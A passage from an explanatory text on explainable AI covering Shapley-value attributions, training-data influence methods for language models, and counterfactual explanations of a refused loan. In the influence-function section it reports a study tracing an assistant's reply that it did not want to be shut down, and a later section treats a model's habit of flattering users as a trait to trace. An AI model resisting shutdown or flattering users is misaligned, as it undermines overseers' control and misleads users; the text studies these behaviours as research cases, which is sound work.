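Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a small example in which the two rules disagree. Two binary features are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. For the input (1, 1), the value functions are:

| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
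| None | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Knowing that x₂ = 1 leaves x₁ at its overall average of ½ under the interventional rule, but implies that x₁ = 1 under the conditional rule.

The interventional Shapley values are ½ for x₁ and 0 for x₂, because x₁ adds ½ in either order and x₂ adds nothing. With the conditional rule, whichever feature comes first adds ½ and the other adds nothing, so each averages ¼, and x₂ gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

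The conditional rule also gives credit to unused features when models are trained on real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Body mass index was not an input, but the conditional rule still gave it credit when they included it in the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a diabetes model that used only three of ten features, and the conditional rule gave nonzero scores to the other seven.

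Suppose that x₁ records whether an applicant lives in a certain district, x₂ records her ethnic group, and the two coincide perfectly. The bank's claim that its model does not use ethnicity is true of the formula and consistent with the interventional score of 0. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that the conditional score could mislead an analyst into believing that the function is sensitive to the protected feature. But the model outputs 1 for everyone in one group and 0 for everyone in the other, just as it would if it used ethnicity directly. Chen and colleagues therefore see conditional scores as a way to detect hidden dependence on a feature that the developer left out, though they note that an ordinary correlation analysis can do this too. Comparing the average output for each group would be simpler still.

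*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) explains the confusion by separating several meanings of "irrelevant". A feature is functionally irrelevant if changing it never changes the output, and statistically irrelevant if the output is unrelated to it across the population. Demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, requires a protected characteristic to be statistically irrelevant to the prediction. In the district example, ethnicity is functionally irrelevant, but the model fails demographic parity as badly as any model could.

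A single score of zero is weak evidence even that the model's output doesn't depend on a feature, because positive and negative effects can cancel. For example, a model might output 1 when exactly one of two binary features, x₁ and x₂, is 1, and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), switching x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if x₁ is switched first and lowers it by 1 if x₂ is switched first. These effects average to a Shapley value of 0 for x₁, although the output depends on it. A list of the model's inputs would show more reliably than any score whether ethnicity is one of them.

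### What each rule costs

The interventional rule needs the model's output for people who can't exist. In the two-feature example, it combines x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1, which never happens. This affects the scores, as a comparison of three models shows. All three give the same output for every real person:

| Model | Output at (0, 0) and (1, 1) | Output at (0, 1) | Interventional scores at (1, 1) | Conditional scores at (1, 1) |
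|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 and 1 | 0 | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |
| x₂ | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 and ½ | ¼ and ¼ |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 0 and 1 | −10 | 5.5 and −5 | ¼ and ¼ |

The interventional scores correctly distinguish three different formulas, but only by using inputs that never occur. Kumar and colleagues object that a model has learned little about such inputs, so its outputs for them shouldn't influence an explanation of a real case. In their example, a developer has added x₃ = x₁ × x₂ to a dataset as a feature. Filling in x₃ separately almost always produces a combination that breaks this rule, and a developer who wants to hide something can exploit how the model behaves on such combinations.

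Janzing and colleagues still consider the interventional rule the right one. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers that go into the program. Anyone can run the program on x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, even though no person can have that combination of features. This is a good argument for using the rule to explain how the program works. It is less convincing for a neural network than for a simple formula, because a network's behaviour far from its training data may have little to do with its behaviour on real cases.

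The conditional rule avoids impossible inputs, but someone has to estimate how the features depend on each other for each of the 2ᵈ sets of known features. Sundararajan and Najmi show what can go wrong if the program looks only for exact matches in the data. Suppose nobody else has exactly Dana's income, debt percentage or number of inquiries. Any one of these then identifies her, so whichever feature is added first accounts for the whole 60-point gap between her score and the average. All three features get −20, although debt accounts for 30 points in the formula. Counting near matches helps, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be.

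Conditional scores also depend on which features the explanation includes. In the two-feature example, adding a third identical copy reduces each score from ¼ to ⅙, and listing x₁ alone raises its score to ½. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore produce different scores if only one lists a sensitive feature and its perfect proxy separately. They call the choice between the two rules a "catch-22" and advise against Shapley values except in narrow settings where their meaning is clear.

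Chen and colleagues take a more moderate position. They describe the interventional rule as "true to the model" and the conditional rule as "true to the data", and argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. They support this with two experiments.

In the first experiment, they trained a model on LendingClub loans to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and changed up to ten of them to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because an interventional score in a linear formula is the change in output from moving that feature to its average. The experiment confirms that interventional scores describe the model, but it doesn't test whether the changes would make anyone more likely to repay.

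The second experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response from them, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because they spread credit to genes the model had dropped. But interventional scores did about as well when the model was a different kind of regression, one that spreads weight across correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while part of the conditional calculation took six hours.

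In principle, a developer could report both kinds of score. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes a way to combine them by splitting each Shapley value into parts.

### A feature that only removes noise

Both rules can also give credit to a feature that helps the model but predicts nothing by itself. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the model must predict a signal z from two features. The measurement x₁ is z plus noise η, and x₂ is η alone. The best model is x₁ − x₂, because the noise cancels.

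Statisticians call x₂ a *suppressor variable*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. A model may still need a patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual, because normal blood pressure depends on age.

Suppose z and η are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. There are four equally likely cases:

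| Outcome z | Noise η | x₁ | x₂ | Interventional scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 and −1 | 1 and 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 and −1 | −½ and −½ |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 and 1 | −1 and 0 |

On its own, x₂ predicts z no better than a coin toss. Yet in the second row, the interventional rule gives x₂ all the credit. This is faithful to the model, since x₁ is at its average of 0 and the output of 1 comes entirely from subtracting x₂. But it would mislead a researcher who took it as evidence that x₂ predicts the outcome. The conditional rule takes the correlation into account but still gives x₂ half the credit in that row.

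Wilming and colleagues worked out the scores for a more general version of this problem. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both kinds of SHAP value all gave the suppressor a nonzero score. Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, did not. In the table's example, it gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. But checking features one at a time can miss those that are related to the outcome only in combination. If the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two independent coin tosses comes up heads, the two tosses together determine the outcome, but neither is related to it alone.

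Haufe and colleagues argue that a feature should get a nonzero score only if it is statistically related to the outcome, a requirement they call the *statistical association property*. Without it, they say, people can't reliably use attributions to check a model against expert knowledge, make scientific discoveries or decide what to change. The requirement is reasonable for those purposes, but a developer deciding which inputs to delete needs to know which ones the model uses. Deleting x₂ would reduce the model's accuracy from 100% to 75%, because x₁ is 0 in half the cases and the model would have to guess in those. Haufe and colleagues accept that developers may need this information, and conclude that no single explanation can serve every purpose.

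Suppressors also complicate claims about protected characteristics. Suppose z is an applicant's ability to do a job, x₁ is a test score that favours one group, and x₂ is the applicant's group. A hiring model that uses only the test gives one group an average of 1 and the other an average of −1. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ brings both averages to 0, so the model's output is unrelated to group even though group is one of its inputs. The district model's output, by contrast, matches ethnicity exactly without using it as an input.

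### Effects on the output and effects in the world

Janzing and colleagues make clear that the interventions in "interventional" Shapley values change only the program's inputs. Changing Dana's inquiries from three to one raises her score by 20 points. Whether she would then be more likely to repay depends on why borrowers with many inquiries default more often. If inquiries are a symptom of money trouble, removing them from her file leaves the trouble in place. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where treating a symptom may change a model's prediction without affecting the underlying condition.

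Conditional scores can be just as misleading about causes. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) simulate patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Without the noise, a reading of 125 could come from a diabetic patient who ate nothing or a healthy patient who ate 100 grams. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more carbohydrates are therefore less likely to have diabetes, and they get negative scores for breakfast. Someone could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes, although breakfast has no effect on diabetes in the simulation.

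Martin and Haufe propose a version of the Shapley value that uses a diagram of what causes what in the world to give breakfast a score of zero. In general, nobody can work out such a diagram from observational data alone.

A score of zero doesn't rule out a real effect either. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which one variable affects an outcome only through another. For example, losing a job might lead people to miss payments, which might lead to default. If a model already uses missed payments, employment status adds no predictive information, so it could get an interventional score of zero even though keeping people in work would prevent defaults.

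## How is an output traced back to training data?

Scores for the inputs take the trained model as given, so they can't show which past loans produced the penalty for Dana's inquiries. The direct way to find out is to delete a loan, train the model again and compare her two scores, which is called *leave-one-out retraining*. For an output f and a training example zⱼ, the result is:

ψⱼ = f(model trained without zⱼ) − f(model trained on everything)

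The bank could do this for every loan, because fitting a formula with four parameters takes a moment. It is impractical for a large language model. For *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model of 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages of web text. Leaving out each passage in turn would take 365 million more training runs. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimate that a single run for a current model costs millions of dollars.

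Even a single retraining can give a misleading result, because training usually involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. Researchers therefore either average over several runs or fix the random choices in advance. Most of the methods below are designed to estimate the leave-one-out result from one or a few training runs.

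### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, borrowed a tool from statistics that replaces deletion with a tiny change in weight. Let J(θ) be the average training loss, and give example z a little extra weight ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε × L(z, θ)

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every ε:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε × ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

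Now differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term becomes H × dθ/dε, where H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of J. The second becomes ∇L(z, θ̂). Rearranging gives:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so deleting one means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying by the gradient of the output then gives the *influence function* estimate:

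change in f ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient of the example's loss measures how strongly the example influences the parameters. The inverse Hessian measures how easily the parameters move in response, which depends on how tightly the training data constrain them. The gradient of f measures how much that movement affects the output in question, often called the *query*. Usually f is the loss on the query, and a positive result then means that deleting the example would make the model worse on the query. Some papers add a minus sign because they measure the effect of adding the example, so a published score needs a note on its sign convention.

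Including the Hessian changes which training examples are identified as helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every 7 in the training set appeared to help the model recognise a certain 7 in the test set. With it, some of those 7s turned out to be harmful, because they were quite unlike the test image by the model's measure of similarity.

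### Five numbers

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and estimates the mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 by minimising the average of (z − θ)². The estimate is 10. Deleting the 30 lowers it to 5.

For the influence estimate, the gradient of the loss on 30 is 2 × (10 − 30) = −40, and the Hessian is 2. With n = 5, the estimated change is (1/5) × (1/2) × (−40) = −4.

| Deleted number | New mean | True change | Influence estimate |
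|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | +2 | +1.6 |
| 4 | 11.5 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| 6 | 11 | +1 | +0.8 |
| 8 | 10.5 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| 30 | 5 | −5 | −4 |

Every estimate is four-fifths of the true change because the formula uses the Hessian computed from all five numbers, including the one being removed. Removing the 30 leaves four numbers and lowers the curvature from 2 to 1.6. Using 1.6 in the formula gives the exact change, −5. The estimates still rank the numbers correctly, and the error shrinks as the dataset grows. With 40,000 numbers, each estimate would be too small by one part in 40,000.

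Influence functions can be inaccurate even with a large dataset. In Bacha and George's regression with 1,000 examples, deleting the only example with information about x₂ reduces the prediction from 2.4 to 0, but the influence function predicts a drop of only 0.48. That example supplies four-fifths of the curvature for its parameter, and the penalty supplies the rest. The formula keeps that curvature fixed when the example is removed, so the estimate is least accurate when one training example matters most.

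Deleting several examples also widens the gap between the estimated and actual change. Removing both 8 and 30 lowers the mean by 6, to 4, but the two estimates add up to a drop of 3.6.

Estimating the effect on an output can add further error. Suppose the query is the number 6, with squared error as its loss. Deleting the 30 reduces that loss from 16 to 1. The formula instead multiplies the gradient of the query loss, 8, by the estimated parameter change, −4. This gives a change of −32 and a loss of −16, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula extends the initial slope of the loss in a straight line, but the actual curve flattens and then rises.

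### What a neural network breaks

The derivation assumes that the loss has second derivatives and a single minimum, and that training reached that minimum. A linear or logistic regression with a penalty on its weights meets these conditions. Neural networks generally don't, because many settings of their parameters fit the data about equally well and developers often stop training early. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions, so the formula no longer describes how a minimum shifts when the training data change.

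The usual fix is to replace H with G + λI. Here G is an approximation to the Hessian with no negative curvature, and the *damping* term λ adds a little curvature in every direction. Grosse and colleagues explain that the score then estimates how the finished model's parameters would shift if one example's weight changed, rather than what training from scratch without the example would produce. The shift is calculated with a penalty for altering the model's other outputs or moving far from its current parameters. Grosse and colleagues expect the score to miss larger reorganisations during training, such as the formation of new circuits inside the network.

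*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of the scores is sensitive to the choice of λ and that there is no clear ground truth to tune it against. It also describes a bias against examples that the model has learned well. If the loss on an example is close to zero, its gradient usually is too, and so is its score, even if the model learned the fact in question from that example.

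The Hessian of a large model is also too big to store, let alone invert. It has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters and about 2.7 × 10²¹ for one with 52 billion.

### Gradient similarity and TracIn

The method that needs the least computation drops the Hessian and takes the dot product of two gradients, one of the loss on the training example and one of the loss on the query. If the gradients point the same way, a training step that reduces the loss on the example also reduces the loss on the query.

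*TracIn*, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, applies this idea over the whole training run. Each time the model trains on an example, the loss on the query moves a little, and TracIn adds up those movements. Measuring every one would take too long, so the practical version uses *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training:

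TracIn score = the sum, over checkpoints t, of ηₜ × ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(query, θₜ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. A positive score means that training on z reduced the loss on the query.

The choice of checkpoints can change the sign of the score. In the five-number example, let the query be 6 and the learning rate 0.01. At the start, with θ = 0, training on the 30 pushes θ up towards 6, and the score is 0.01 × (−60) × (−12) = 7.2. Once θ has reached 10, the same example pushes it further past 6, and the score is 0.01 × (−40) × 8 = −3.2. A developer who saved only the last checkpoint would see that the 30 does harm, but not that it helped earlier in training.

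Unlike leave-one-out retraining, TracIn keeps the training set fixed and tracks how the model changes during training, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains. It credits an example with the change made when the model trained on it, even if later steps reversed that change. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that a few outliers with very large gradients also get inflated scores. Dividing each gradient by its length fixes this but discards real differences in how strongly examples affect the model.

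### Cheaper substitutes for the Hessian

Koh and Liang used the Hessian without constructing the full matrix. They estimated the product of its inverse and the query gradient through repeated small corrections. Each correction takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and every query can require thousands of them.

Grosse and colleagues instead used *EK-FAC* (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, it first treats the incoming signals as independent of the gradients at the layer's output, so that two small matrices can replace one enormous one. It then re-estimates the curvature along each direction defined by those matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and so a million weights, EK-FAC stores three million numbers instead of the trillion entries in that layer's part of the Hessian.

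This made influence functions possible for language models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with 300 million before. But computing a gradient for every training passage still takes about as much computation as training the model, and the usual method repeats that work for each query. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One kept only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which risks discarding passages that are related in meaning but not in wording. The other compressed dozens of queries so that they could share one pass through the training text. In this way they searched at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens, which was still only a fraction of the training data. They also left out the attention layers and studied models before fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

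One query was an assistant's reply that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

No single training passage had much effect on a reply. On the study's scale, a score of 1 means that adding another copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. None of the eight queries the study plotted for the largest model had a passage that scored above 1, and scores above 0.1, an increase of about 11%, were rare. An answer may therefore have no single source document.

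*TrackStar*, from Chang and colleagues, avoids repeated passes by compressing each training gradient once and keeping it:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a passage.
2. Divide each entry by the typical size of the gradient for that parameter, so that a few unusually active parameters don't dominate.
3. Multiply by a random matrix that reduces billions of entries to 65,536 while roughly preserving dot products.
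4. Apply a correction that stands in for the Hessian. It also plays down whatever the queries have in common, such as the phrase "is located in the following country".
5. Scale the result to length 1.

The score is the dot product of the passage's vector and the query's vector. Storing the vectors for 365 million passages takes about 24 trillion numbers, but any later query can reuse them. Because the vectors are scaled to length 1, scores run from −1 to 1, so they rank passages but no longer estimate how much an output would change.

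Other recent methods avoid parts of this calculation. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, sample many parameter settings near the trained one and look at how the loss on a training example and the output vary together. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start from the generated text, which has some logic because swapping the query and the training example leaves their part of the influence formula unchanged. They adjust one copy of the model towards the text and another away from it, then rank the training passages by the absolute difference in loss between the two copies. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether a passage made the text more or less likely.

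### Learning from models trained on random subsets

*Datamodels* come closer to real retraining. A researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each model's output for the query, and fits a simple formula that predicts the output based on which examples were in the subset. ContextCite does the same with the sentences of a prompt, but datamodels require training a model for every measurement.

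The size of the subsets affects the result. Among the ten possible subsets of three of the five numbers, those with the 30 have means that average 13.33 and those without it have means that average 5, so including the 30 adds 8.33. In the full set it adds only 5, because it is one of five numbers instead of one of three. Scores from models trained on half the data therefore measure each example's effect when fewer other examples dilute it.

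*TRAK* (2023) needs far fewer models. Its procedure has four steps: train some models or collect checkpoints, compute a gradient for each example, compress the gradients with a random matrix, and combine them into scores. It treats the network as if its output were a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. The problem then looks like logistic regression, for which the influence function has a simple form. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) gives the scores for one model as:

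φ(query)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

φ(query) is the compressed gradient of the query, Φ stacks up those of the training examples, and Q records how far the model still is from the right answer on each. ΦᵀΦ does the work of the Hessian. Averaging over several models reduces the noise from any one training run.

Sources classify TRAK differently. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) calls it a retraining-based method because its models are trained on random subsets of the data, while the survey by Deng and colleagues treats it as a variant of the influence function. The survey's label fits better because TRAK calculates scores inside each model and uses the other models to smooth those scores, whereas datamodels learn from the differences between retrained models.

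*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that too much compression in TRAK can shrink the scores of influential examples until they are hard to tell from those of unrelated ones.

### Following the training run

An influence function looks only at the finished model, so it can't tell whether an example appeared in the first hour of training or the last. Methods based on *unrolling* follow the effect of an example from the step that used it to the end. If a model trains on one example at a time, skipping z at step k changes the final parameters by approximately:

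η × (I − ηH) × … × (I − ηH) × ∇L(z, θₖ)

The formula has one bracket for every later step, each with that step's own Hessian and learning rate. These brackets, which TracIn leaves out, describe forgetting. With a learning rate of 0.1, each later step multiplies the effect by 0.8 in a direction with a curvature of 2, so only 11% remains after ten steps. In a direction with a curvature of 0.02, 98% remains after ten steps.

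Exact unrolling needs the parameters from every training step. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), Bae, Lin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no case where it had been used on a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, *SOURCE*, divides training into a few segments and uses the average gradients and Hessians for each. It needed only six checkpoints in their experiments. The segments also make SOURCE suitable for models trained in several stages, because it can estimate the effect of deleting a passage from the first stage only. An ordinary influence function assumes that the final parameters are optimal for all the stages at once, which may not be true if the model has forgotten some earlier material.

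*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) makes fewer approximations. It computes the exact derivative of an output with respect to the weight of every training example by working backwards through the whole training run. It also fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so its scores apply to one particular model rather than to the average result of retraining. These scores are closer to what a reader of a model card would want to know.

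MAGIC calculates the derivative exactly, but the derivative only approximates the effect of deleting data. If the five-number model trained until it reached the mean, MAGIC's estimate for the 30 would still be −4. Its predictions are therefore nearly perfect when Ilyas and Engstrom delete 1% of the data and less accurate when they delete 20%. The method also needs a training procedure in which small changes to the weights have smooth effects, so many standard procedures have to be modified first.

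MAGIC uses three to five times as much compute for each query as training the model does. This is far less than TRAK or EK-FAC needs for a single query on a small image classifier, but MAGIC's total compute grows with every further query, while theirs barely changes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) presents a method meant to recover the scores for many queries together.

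Most methods that follow the training run assume plain gradient descent, in which each step is proportional to the gradient. Developers mostly use AdamW, which keeps a running average of past gradients and divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradient. Suppose two parameters have steady gradients of 10 and 0.1. Plain gradient descent moves the first a hundred times as far as the second, but AdamW moves them by about the same amount. Deleting an example also changes the averages that AdamW uses in later steps.

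In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived *AdamW-influence* to follow these updates. Its scores matched the actual effect of skipping an example better than the plain version's did in all four of their settings. The method is still a first-order estimate, so errors build up when the learning rate is high or when many training steps follow the one that used the example.

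### How far the methods have scaled

Since 2023 the main advance has been in how much training text a search can cover, not in the size of the model.

| Work | Largest model (parameters) | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC | 52 billion | About 5 billion tokens, a sample of the training text |
| Chang and colleagues, TrackStar | 8 billion | All 160 billion tokens |
| Kreer and colleagues, Bayesian influence functions | About 3 billion | Up to 50 million tokens |
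| Ilyas and Engstrom, MAGIC | 2 billion | Fine-tuning data only |
| Deng and colleagues, AdamW-influence | 1 billion | Fine-tuning data only |
| Bae and colleagues, SOURCE | 120 million | A small set of Wikipedia articles |

The methods that follow training most closely are near the bottom. For a large language model, a developer must currently choose between a rougher estimate over all the training text and a more careful one over a small part of it.

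### Matching text

A developer can also search the training text for passages that resemble the output, without using the model. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, ranks passages by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its open OLMo models, searches for long word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training data.

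When a text search matches an output to a training passage, the match proves that the passage was in the training data, but not that the model would have answered differently without it. If a thousand web pages state the same lending rule, a text search can find them all, but leave-one-out retraining would give each page a score near zero because the other 999 would still be in the training data. The same happens when repeated sentences in a prompt are removed one at a time.

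Chang and colleagues found that some influential passages made the answer more likely without stating the fact, for instance by repeating a common name. BM25 was still better than TrackStar at finding passages that did state the fact. They call finding such passages "attribution" and reserve "influence" for the effect on the model, so their "attribution" is almost the opposite of what "training data attribution" usually means.

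Bae and colleagues point out that text matching can't identify harmful examples either, because similarity has no equivalent of a negative score. But a match is enough for some purposes. A publisher can check whether a model has reproduced its article by comparing the article with the model's output, and a causal estimate would add little.

### From one answer to a trait

Sometimes a developer wants to explain a habit, such as flattering users, rather than a particular answer. Running an influence function on one flattering reply about a loan might mostly turn up training passages about loans. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the output with a measure of the habit.

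As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, its *activations*. Researchers can often find a direction v in those numbers that corresponds to a trait, for example by training a simple classifier to separate flattering replies from neutral ones. The strength of the trait for an input x is then the dot product of v and the activations a(x), and Concept Influence puts its gradient where the gradient of the query loss used to be:

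∇[v · a(x)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The rest of the formula is unchanged, and the calculation takes about as long. For 1,000 training examples, Kowal and colleagues' version took 1,170 seconds, against 1,161 for an ordinary influence function. They then derive faster versions by dropping terms. *Projection Difference*, which took 142 seconds, uses no gradients. It compares the activations for the training answer with those for the answer the model would already give, and measures the difference along v. *Vector Filter*, which took 57 seconds, drops the comparison and measures only how strongly the training example shows the trait.

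In tests on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, removing the examples that these methods ranked highest and then fine-tuning again reduced the unwanted trait. But Vector Filter's scores are only a limited guide to which examples caused the trait. It can give a flattering example a high score even if the model already flatters users in that way and would learn nothing from it. All three versions also depend on v. If the classifier has learned to recognise politeness instead of flattery, they will select polite examples, and the developer may delete the wrong data.

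## How is a decision explained to the person it affects?

The bank refused Dana a loan because she scored 520, below its cut-off of 540. Even a complete list of the past loans behind her score would not explain the refusal, because the decision also depended on the cut-off. If she asks why the bank refused her instead of approving her, the answer has to account for the 20 points she was short. Her contributions of −10 for income, −30 for debt and −20 for inquiries instead account for the 60 points between her score and that of an average applicant, who scores 580 and passes.

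A person may also intervene between the score and the decision, like the loan officer who couldn't confirm Dana's job. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) note in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* that lending decisions are usually more complex than applying a cut-off to the score, and that a person guided by the model may make them. Their method covers only the model's part.

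### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

A *counterfactual explanation* states a change to the input that would have produced a different decision. For Dana, one would be "if your debt payments had been 35% of your income, the bank would have approved the loan". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, consider using such statements to understand a decision, contest it and alter future ones. The bank can check a counterfactual explanation just by running the model again on the altered application.

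Many changes would get Dana to 540, so developers usually look for the smallest. Formally, they want:

the input c that minimises d(x, c), subject to f(c) ≥ 540

Here d is the distance between the real application and the altered one, and someone must choose how to measure it. Suppose applicants typically differ by 20,000 dollars in income, 15 percentage points in debt payments and one inquiry. The table shows four ways of measuring the distance and the smallest change under each.

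| Distance | Income | Debt payments | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, with income in thousands of dollars | +$190 | −0.4 points | −1.9 |
| Straight line, each feature divided by its typical difference | +$5,700 | −6.4 points | −0.14 |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by its typical difference | none | −10 points | none |
| Number of features changed | +$20,000, or | −10 points, or | −2 |

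The first row is useless as advice. It counts a change of one inquiry as equal to a change of 1,000 dollars in income, so nearly all the points come from inquiries, and nobody can have 1.1 inquiries. Measuring income in single dollars would change the answer again. The second row is better balanced, but Dana would have to adjust everything slightly, including a seventh of an inquiry. The last two rows give advice that could go in a letter.

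They still don't show what Dana can do about it. She might pay off some debt, but she can't raise her income by half on demand, and she can only wait for old inquiries to stop counting. Nair and colleagues suggest measuring the distance only along the features an applicant can change most easily. This is sensible if the purpose is advice. But if two of the three inquiries belong to someone else with the same name, correcting the file would bring Dana to 540 at once, and a search restricted to her own behaviour would leave out inquiries.

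Changing one feature can also change another. If Dana takes out a cheaper loan to pay off her existing ones, her debt payments might fall from 45% to 38% of her income, which adds 14 points. But applying for that loan puts a fourth inquiry on her file, which subtracts 10 points and leaves her score at 524. The counterfactual was correct about the formula, but it held her other features fixed.

Nair and colleagues raise two further problems. The bank estimates the line between approval and refusal from data, so its position is uncertain, and an applicant who makes the smallest possible change might be refused again after the bank retrains the model. The comparison also differs between applicants, which could make it hard to explain to many customers. That seems a minor problem, since each customer is asking about her own application.

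### Conditions that guarantee a refusal

A *rule-based explanation* gives conditions under which the model always, or nearly always, produces the same result. One rule that covers Dana is:

If income is below $60,000, debt payments are at least 45% of income and there are at least three inquiries, the score is below 540.

This rule has no exceptions, because even an applicant exactly at all three limits would score only 600 + 60 − 90 − 30 = 540. Leaving out the income condition makes the rule shorter but creates exceptions, since someone who earns 70,000 dollars and has Dana's debts and inquiries scores 550. A developer who publishes a rule should therefore say how many applicants it covers and how often it is right. If 50 of every 1,000 applicants who meet the shorter rule score 540 or more, it is right 95% of the time.

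A rule involves no assumption about what Dana can change, so it suits facts that nobody can alter quickly, such as the age of a credit history. It is a poor guide to action, though, because the bank can still refuse an applicant who no longer meets all three of its conditions. If Dana cuts her debt payments to 44%, the rule no longer covers her, but her score rises only to 522 and the bank still refuses her.

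### Ranked reasons

The explanation US law requires from lenders is less informative than either. When a lender refuses credit, cuts it or declines to increase it (an *adverse action*), the customer is entitled to the *principal reasons*. The lender only has to list factors, without amounts, so Dana wouldn't learn that debt payments of 35% would have been enough. To act on the list, she has to assume that each factor counts separately and that improving any of them would help.

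To rank the factors, the lender needs a group to compare the applicant with. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two methods that the official interpretation of the US rules gives as examples. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those at or slightly above the passing score. It may also use another method.

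Suppose applicants just above the bank's cut-off average 50,000 dollars in income, 40% in debt payments and three inquiries, the same as the applicant in the earlier example who just passes.

| Factor | Dana compared with all applicants | Dana compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | −10 |
| Debt payments | −30 | −10 |
| Inquiries | −20 | 0 |
| Two principal reasons | Debt payments, inquiries | Income, debt payments |

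Both letters would follow an official example, but they give different reasons for the same refusal. The second comparison fits Dana's question better because its contributions add up to the 20 points she was short. However, it leaves out inquiries, because people who just pass also tend to have three and make up for them elsewhere. Dana would still have got the loan with two fewer inquiries.

### How Wells Fargo researchers select the reasons

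For a formula without interactions, the contributions are simple subtractions. Nair and colleagues, who worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, wanted a procedure for more complicated models. The company later filed a patent application for it. It works as follows:

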